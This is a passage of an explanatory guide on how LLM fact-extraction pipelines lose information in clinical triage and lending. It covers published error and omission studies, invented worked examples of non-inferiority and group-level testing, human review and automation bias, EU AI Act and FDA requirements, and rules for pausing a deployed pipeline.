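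They tried two reasoners, GPT-5.4 and a statistical program that had learned from examples how each source tends to err. The table shows each reasoner's accuracy.

| Reasoner | Extracted facts | Reference facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.4% | 73.5% |
| Trained program | 80.3% | 82.3% |

Perfect extraction would have raised the score by only about 2 points with either reasoner, while replacing GPT-5.4 with the trained program raised it by about 9. Most of the avoidable error was therefore in the reasoning. The best of four language models that read the written sources directly scored 70.0%, so extraction neither helped nor hurt GPT-5.4 much.

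Yang and colleagues' extractor entered the wrong value about 7% of the time, but each question had five sources, so one bad entry often did little harm. A single patient's message has no other sources to make up for an error. The trained program was also tested in the same simulated world it had learned from, which few clinics could arrange. The comparison is therefore safer to apply to other pipelines than the numbers are. In a real clinic, people have to produce the reference facts, and the extraction studies found errors in human entries too.

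The same experiment shows why a record should name the source of each fact. A method that gave every source an equal vote scored about 69%, while relying on the single best source for each question scored 77.3%. If a record includes "exercises daily" but not whether this came from a planner or a device, the reasoner cannot give the planner less weight.

### True facts with the wrong connections

Extractors can also combine real details incorrectly, as one did with the biopsy date on LongHealth. *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (Tan and D’Souza, 2026) measured this on 52 scientific papers from five fields. A meta-analysis combines results from many studies, so each entry must link a cause, an outcome, a statistical method, any conditions and the size of the effect.

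GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-VL often found individual items. Their average F1 was about 0.7 for a study's country or sample size. It fell to 0.26 for pairs of cause and outcome, to 0.21 when the models also had to attach the right method, and to 0.00 for complete entries. The scoring was strict, since one wrong item made the whole entry wrong. A single expert prepared the reference data.

In the tasks that involved cause-outcome pairs, 15.5% of the incorrect entries had the cause and outcome reversed. In the tasks that also required a method, 21.6% of the incorrect entries contained a genuine pair attached to the wrong method, effect size or condition. This happened most often when a paper analysed the same variables several times. A program that searches for quotations would accept many of these entries, because every item appears in the source.

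The models also missed a larger share of the results in papers that had many. Tan and D'Souza report that the models found 45% of complete entries in papers with up to five results and 32% in papers with more than 30. These percentages are hard to reconcile with an F1 of 0.00 on the same task, so they may come from looser matching. Small losses led to large errors when the next step was a calculation. The models' F1 for extracting sample sizes was 0.66 in one comparison, but they correctly counted the studies with more than 100 participants only 20% of the time.

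The models were more accurate when they read one paper at a time. Qwen3-VL's average F1 fell from 0.35 to 0.18 when it read all the papers in a field together, and GPT-5.2's fell from 0.28 to 0.24. A lawyer with a file of 20 witness statements should therefore extract each statement separately. The developer should also score whole entries, because a record that swaps the doses of a patient's two medicines has every name and number right but both entries wrong.

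### Conclusions that become too broad

Summaries of scientific papers often omit the limits on a finding. One paper reported that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as an effective and safe option for improving blood sugar control in young people with the disease. It omitted the doses, the duration and the lack of effect on body mass index.

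In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it dropped a quantity from its subject, changed a result from the past to the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For medical abstracts, such conclusions were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in summaries by ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B than in the originals. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. A change of tense may be harmless, so these figures overstate the share of summaries that would mislead a doctor. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

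Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. In Lee and colleagues' study, a prompt that listed the comparisons and caveats to keep reduced flips. The tasks were different, but together the results suggest that naming the qualifiers works better than asking for accuracy in general. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0, the least random setting, reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

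Sometimes the uncertainty is already missing from the source text. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, a 2026 study of one language model, found that in some fields the model interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. An extractor should therefore read the full paper when it is available.

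### How often clinical summaries omit something

Published omission rates for clinical summaries range from about 3% to 61%, largely because researchers count different things. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check notes that a model had written from consultations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports their results as an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate (the share of statements with no basis in the source) of 1.47%. According to TORTUS, the researchers' company, the study covered 49,590 transcript sentences and 12,999 note sentences, and 30% of the hallucinations were negation errors.

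Studies that count summaries with at least one omission report higher rates than those that count omissions per sentence, because each summary covers many sentences. If omissions were independent and occurred at a rate of 3.45% per sentence, 97% of notes on 100-sentence consultations would lack something. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, cited by Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) in *OmitEHR*, covered 100 visits and found that GPT-4 left out clinically relevant information in 47% of its summaries. Individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, but a low average doesn't rule out a few dangerous omissions.

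*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest omission rates. It used GPT-5 to identify source sentences that were important but missing from summaries by Llama 3.3 70B. The rate was 9.3% for radiology reports, whose summaries were 1.6 times shorter than the source, and 61.0% for hospital discharge summaries, which were ten times shorter. A summary can hardly keep most of a document ten times its length, so the second figure partly reflects a broad definition of importance. It is also a reason to decide what a record must contain before setting its length.

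Omissions also seem to be more common than hallucinations. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 AI summaries of patients' charts in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. Likewise, almost two thirds of the extractors' errors on LongHealth were omissions.

Lin and colleagues built a program to find such omissions automatically. Trained on 5,000 hospital admissions, it ranks the sentences in a new patient's notes by how likely clinicians would be to cover them in their own summaries. A language model then checks whether the summary being screened covers the top 100. In a test with 25 admissions, two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked omissions for each summary. On average, 5.6 of the ten were confirmed as clinically meaningful by at least one clinician, compared with 3.3 when a language model did the ranking. Screening a summary cost between 3 and 13 cents.

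A triage service could use a similar program to send possible omissions back to its extractor. It should not pass the omitted sentences directly to the reasoner, because they might contain a misleading cue. The program learns from what clinicians usually include, so it may give a low rank to a rare detail that decides the case. Few clinics have thousands of patients' messages, each with a clinician's summary, to train it on.

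The other option is to show the omissions to a person. In 75 reviews by clinicians, Bedi and colleagues found that flagging likely omissions raised the share identified from 50.4% to 79.0% without lengthening the review. The share that clinicians identified themselves rose only to 60.3%, so much of the gain apparently came from flags they did not act on. For long documents, the system flagged 62% to 72% of the source sentences, so the reviewer still has to read most of the original.

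### Find and repair each kind of loss

A developer can test for each kind of loss with two source texts that differ in only one respect. If the extractor produces the same record for both, it has lost that difference. The developer needs to test for leakage again after each repair, because restoring wording can also restore a misleading cue. The examples below are invented.

| Type of loss | Example | Test | Repair |
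|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifier | "Revenue rose 8%, below our forecast of 12%" becomes "revenue rose 8%" | Change the forecast to 5% and see whether the record changes | Require a comparison for every figure and an entry for exceptions |
| Time order | The record lists a tablet and chest tightness but not which came first | Reverse the order of the two events | Give each event a date or a place in the sequence |
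| Speaker | "My daughter says I fainted" becomes "fainted" | Change who reports the event | Add a speaker field to every entry |
| Uncertainty | "The pain may have started on Monday" becomes "pain started on Monday" | Replace "may have started" with "started" | Add a certainty field and keep the patient's own estimate |
| Link between facts | The record lists two medicines but exchanges their doses | Exchange the doses in the source text | Keep linked facts in one entry and score the whole entry |
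| Absence of a finding | "I'm not breathless" disappears | Delete the denial from the source text | Offer "present", "denied" and "not mentioned" as separate values |

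## Decide whether the accuracy cost is acceptable in high-stakes use

Even a repaired record will probably lose some information. Whether a clinic or a lender can accept the remaining loss depends on things that overall accuracy doesn't measure: which errors the loss causes, who they harm, and what would happen without the pipeline.

### Set the limits before the test

The decision has four steps:

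1. Name what the pipeline would replace.
2. For each serious error, write down the largest increase that would be tolerable.
3. Test the pipeline and the alternative on the same cases, both representative and rare.
4. Use the pipeline, restrict its use or reject it, according to the limits from step 2.

The alternative may be a model that reads the source text directly, a person, or a person assisted by a model. If nurses currently read every message, the clinic has to compare the pipeline with nurses. If the alternative is a model that reads the text directly, the developer should test it with the best simple remedy applied, since the clinic would otherwise run that version. The comparison should also include delay, because a nurse who would judge the man's chest tightness correctly, but only after six hours, is not a safe alternative for him.

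People who know the field should set a separate limit for each serious error before the test, because good results on one measure make people more tolerant of bad results on another. A triage service might accept several more unnecessary hospital visits per 100 patients but almost no more missed emergencies. A lender needs one limit for refusing sound applicants and another for lending to people who cannot repay.

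A random sample of real messages shows how often each error occurs, but it will contain few rare cases. The developer should also collect or write cases in which an unusual fact decides the answer, such as a mild ache in someone who has run out of a blood thinner. The developer should report results for the two sets separately, because pooling them would distort the error rates, and a failure on a rare case deserves investigation even if it barely changes the average.

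### More accurate and less safe

In this invented example, 1,000 patients write to a clinic and 100 of them have an emergency.

| | Direct reading | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed | 10 | 14 |
| False alarms | 90 | 45 |
| Correct answers | 900 | 941 |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 94.1% |

The pipeline makes 41 fewer errors, but four more patients with emergencies are told to wait. Accuracy gives missed emergencies and false alarms equal weight, which few clinicians would defend for chest pain. If one missed emergency is as bad as *w* false alarms, the total harm is 10*w* + 90 for direct reading and 14*w* + 45 for the pipeline. These are equal when 4*w* = 45, so the pipeline is worse if a missed emergency counts for more than 11.25 false alarms.

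Clinicians may never agree on an exact weight, but they only need to agree on which side of 11.25 it falls. If their answers range from 20 to 100, for example, all of them favour direct reading here. The clinic still has to settle the question if the answers fall on both sides of 11.25.

The break-even weight also depends on how common emergencies are. With the same error rates but only 20 emergencies among 1,000 patients, the pipeline would miss 0.8 more emergencies on average and raise 49 fewer false alarms, so the weight would be 61.25. A test set made up of half emergencies would give a weight of 1.25, which does not apply to either clinic.

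When errors are weighted, enough avoided false alarms can outweigh any number of deaths. The limits on serious errors should therefore be applied first, and weights used only to choose among the systems that meet them.

Before rejecting the pipeline, the developer should check whether it is just less cautious than direct reading. To do this, the developer can have the reasoner treat more borderline records as urgent until it raises 90 false alarms, as direct reading does. If the pipeline then misses only eight emergencies, it is better than direct reading at that level of caution. If it still misses 14, the records probably lack the facts that distinguish those patients. The developer should make this adjustment on one set of cases and test the result on another.

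### Show that the pipeline is not much worse

An ordinary statistical test checks for evidence that two systems differ, and a small test will often find none even if one system is considerably more dangerous. *Non-inferiority testing* instead starts by assuming that the new system is worse by at least a chosen margin, and the system passes only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. In practice, the developer calculates a confidence interval for the increase in errors and checks that the whole interval lies below the margin.

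Suppose the clinic will accept at most two more missed emergencies per 100. In the example, the pipeline missed four more than direct reading. The uncertainty in that increase depends on how often the two systems missed the same patients. If both missed seven, direct reading alone missed another three, and the pipeline alone missed another seven, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about −2 to +10 per 100. The pipeline fails the non-inferiority test because the true increase could easily be more than two. An ordinary test would find no significant difference because the interval includes zero, but that doesn't show that the pipeline is as safe as direct reading.

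The hardest version of Chun and Elkins' test fails by this standard too, because its confidence interval extends beyond their margin.

If the two systems were equally safe and disagreed on 10% of emergencies, as they do here, the clinic would need about 2,000 emergencies for an 80% chance of passing such a test. If one message in ten is an emergency, the clinic would have to collect about 20,000 messages. A small clinic cannot collect that many, so it may have to share data with others or restrict what the pipeline does.

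Accuracy losses can also build up across updates. If the developer compares each version only with the previous one and allows two more misses per 100 each time, five updates could add ten misses per 100. The developer should therefore compare every version with the original alternative.

### What a test with no new misses shows

A *new miss* is an emergency that the alternative catches but the pipeline misses. Suppose a clinic tests 300 emergencies and finds no new misses. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. The clinic can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

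When no events occur in *n* cases, the upper limit is approximately 3/*n*. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 emergencies with no new misses. A single new miss among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. For a service that handles 10,000 emergencies a year, even finding no new misses among the 300 is compatible with almost 100 new misses annually.

The limit also applies only to emergencies like those in the sample. If one emergency in 200 involves a lapsed blood thinner, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing no such case.

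### Report results by group

An extraction form usually reflects the way most people describe a problem. When a patient writes "a belt round my ribs", or writes in a second language, less of the description matches the form. The invented results below show how an average can hide the effect on these patients.

| How patients describe the emergency | Emergencies | Missed by direct reading | Missed by pipeline |
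|---|---|---|---|
| Typically | 900 | 90 (10%) | 63 (7%) |
| Atypically | 100 | 10 (10%) | 25 (25%) |
| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 88 (8.8%) |

The pipeline misses 12 fewer emergencies overall but 15 more among people who describe their symptoms atypically. A clinic that looked only at the overall figure in the last row would adopt the pipeline without noticing the increase in that group.

Before the test, the developer should choose groups based on patient characteristics, such as age and native language, and on the kind of message, such as very short ones or ones written by a relative. Rare conditions need their own rows in the results table. For each group, the results should give the number of emergencies, the misses by each system, the new misses and a confidence interval. The limits on serious errors should apply to every group as well as to the total.

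If a group has only 20 emergencies and the pipeline misses none, its true miss rate for that group could still be as high as 14%, so the clinic should treat the pipeline's safety for that group as unknown. If the clinic tests 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level, chance alone will produce about one apparent difference. An unexpected difference is therefore a reason to collect more cases from that group before drawing a conclusion.

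Checking results by ethnicity requires sensitive data, whose use European law restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the EU AI Act in July 2026, widened the legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. That basis now extends to organisations that use high-risk systems and to other AI systems, but only in exceptional cases where the processing is strictly necessary.

### Equal treatment against accuracy

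A less accurate pipeline may be acceptable if it treats people more equally. Two patients with the same symptoms should get the same advice, even if one has a dismissive daughter and the other writes well. Unequal treatment is wrong even when it doesn't harm anyone's health, and a lender that gives identical applicants different answers will struggle to defend either answer. Consistent systems are also easier to correct, because their faults recur in the same kinds of cases.

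Accuracy matters first because the pipeline can miss a patient's emergency. That patient is no better off if the pipeline would have failed everyone else with the same record. And if the extractor drops the fact that distinguishes two patients, giving them the same answer only appears to treat them equally.

Consistent errors also affect the same people every time. If direct reading misses a patient's emergency in one run out of ten, she will probably get the right answer when she writes again. But a patient whose way of writing the extractor misreads may get the wrong answer on every attempt.

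In triage, the argument for accuracy is stronger than the argument for consistency, because the purpose is to find emergencies. A system that told everyone to wait would be perfectly consistent but would miss every emergency. Consistency should determine the choice between two systems only after both have met the limits on serious errors.

In lending or public benefits, much of the conflict disappears when the rules deliberately exclude personal details. But some rules make exceptions for hardship, and if the extractor removes an applicant's account of hardship, she loses an exception the rules allow.

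### Restrict the use when the pipeline fails a limit

A pipeline that is too dangerous to use alone may still be useful if the clinic also runs direct reading and follows whichever answer is more urgent. In the triage example, the clinic would then miss only the seven emergencies that both systems missed. It would have between 90 and 135 false alarms, depending on how many the systems share. If the pipeline ignores the daughter's opinion, a dismissive daughter can no longer lower the urgency, but a needlessly alarmed one can still cause a false alarm.

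A nurse could also read every message on which the two systems disagree, which would be between 55 and 145 of the 1,000. She would still not see the seven emergencies that both systems missed.

The clinic could also use the pipeline only to decide the order in which nurses read messages, so that a nurse eventually reads every one. The error that matters is then a dangerous delay, and the clinic should set a limit for such delays. If one kind of message causes most of the failures, nurses can take over that kind, as long as those patients do not wait longer as a result.

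### What a human reviewer can catch

A reviewer who has only the fact record can spot some false facts, such as an impossible age or two contradictory entries, but not omissions. The clinic therefore has to keep the source text and have someone read a sample of it.

Reviewers with access to the original may still not notice what is missing. The closest evidence comes from Bedi and colleagues' reviews of clinical summaries, in which clinicians found only about half of the omissions unless software flagged them. A nurse working through a queue without being told to look for omissions might well find fewer.

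People also tend to rely too much on a computer's output, which is called *automation bias*. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter warns that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. He adds that people sometimes judge AI decisions poorly, partly because they can't always tell how a model reached its result.

A reviewer should therefore read the message and write down her own judgement before she sees the record or the pipeline's answer. The daughter's opinion in the message could sway her too, although the physicians' judgements in Gourabathina and colleagues' study changed less than the models' did.

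The sample should include records that look complete and concentrate on patients whom the pipeline told to wait. The triage example has 869 such patients, including the 14 missed emergencies. A nurse who rereads 100 of their messages at random and overlooks nothing still has an 18% chance of finding none of the 14. The clinic can measure how often its reviewers overlook a missing fact by planting invented messages whose records leave out something important.

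Only the patient knows what the message was meant to convey. A service can easily show him the record and ask whether anything is missing, but he may not realise that the blood thinner matters.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act places most of its requirements on systems it classes as high-risk, including those used to assess people's creditworthiness and to prioritise patients in emergency care.

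An extractor whose record determines a patient's urgency is probably not exempt from the high-risk class, even if it is assessed on its own. *Recital 53*, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a "narrow procedural task" that may fall outside the class. But according to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidelines exempt only components that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose, and this extractor does contribute to it.

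The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples close to this boundary. A system that extracts keywords from emergency calls and uses them to rank the calls is high-risk, but a system that only transcribes calls and extracts keywords, without evaluating or classifying the calls, is not. A system that summarises medical reports for decisions about healthcare benefits can be exempt, but only if the case handler must review the relevant information in the original reports.

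Having a person make the final decision does not by itself keep a system from being high-risk. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), a recruitment system can be high-risk even if it only supports a human recruiter.

For systems in the high-risk class, four articles matter most here:

- On accuracy, *Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires an "appropriate level" and obliges providers to declare the accuracy and the measures used in the instructions. It sets no minimum percentage. *Recital 74*, from the same Commission edition, ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the state of the art. A provider could declare 94.1% for the triage pipeline, so a clinic should ask for the rate of missed emergencies as well.
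- On oversight, *Article 14*, also in the Commission's edition, requires providers to enable the people in charge to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. It does not mention source texts, but a reviewer who has only the fact record can hardly detect an omission.
- *Article 26*, in the Commission's edition, covers the organisations that use these systems. They must assign competent people to oversee them, monitor their operation and normally keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The logs may not contain the source text, so a clinic should arrange to keep it, within the limits of data protection law.
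- On explanation, *Article 86*, in the Commission's edition, gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of a decision. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. A fact record could help to provide the explanation, and the person may notice that a fact is missing.

The amending regulation postponed most of these duties. Articles 14, 15 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and emergency triage. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law. These products include medical devices, according to an article in the National Law Review, so a triage service that assesses symptoms may fall under the later date.

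The new duties generally do not apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Article 86 was not postponed, so it applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only Annex III systems, and the rules that classify those systems do not apply until December 2027, so it is uncertain how much a person can demand under it before then. It also does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

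The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias may achieve little on its own. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 article, argues that the Act focuses on providers and neglects design and context as causes of the bias. When overseers review a fact record, the screen's design and the time allowed per case are likely to matter more than a warning in the manual.

### What US medical device guidance recommends

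In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) page, a 2016 law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a device. The FDA's current guidance on this exclusion, issued on 29 January 2026, is not binding.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out the relevant criteria. The software must support a healthcare professional, who must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation rather than rely primarily on the software. A service that advises patients directly would not meet them.

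According to a summary in the National Law Review, software that advises clinicians should provide relevant information about the patient, along with what is known and unknown. To fit that description, a record has to include entries such as "blood thinner: not stated" rather than silently omit the medicine.

Urgent uses are harder to keep outside device regulation. Another article in the National Law Review reports that the FDA will consider how time-critical the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a clinician can review the basis for the software's output. For example, a doctor deciding about chest pain has little time to reread the message.

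Software that counts as a device faces further review. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* covers performance validation and usability testing, but it is not yet for implementation.

### Decide in advance when to stop

A pipeline that passes every test can still become unsafe. Patients may start writing through a new app, or the model's provider may replace the model. Before launch, the clinic should write down who has the authority to stop the pipeline and which events require it:

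- A patient comes to serious harm, or nearly does, because the record left out or distorted a fact. The clinic should stop using the pipeline for that kind of message until it has found and repaired the cause.
- The rate of a serious error exceeds its limit, either overall or in one group.
- The model, the prompt or the form changes. The new version should run in the background, without affecting patients, until it has passed the original tests.
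- The records change noticeably, for example because "not stated" becomes much more common.
- The clinic loses its means of detecting errors, because reviewers stop noticing the planted omissions or hospitals stop reporting what happened to patients.

Error rates vary by chance, so the clinic needs a numerical threshold for pausing the pipeline. Suppose a large service tolerates new misses in 1% of emergencies and checks 300 emergencies a month by running direct reading in the background. It would expect about three new misses a month. If it pauses the pipeline whenever it finds eight or more, chance alone will cause a pause in about 1% of months, or at least one pause in about 13% of years. If the true rate rose to 3%, the service would have about a two-in-three chance of pausing in the first month. With a lower threshold, it would catch the increase sooner but pause needlessly more often.

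Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, an organisation with reason to think that a high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. The clinic will need enough nurses to take over the messages that same day, and if it has let them go, it will be reluctant to suspend the system.
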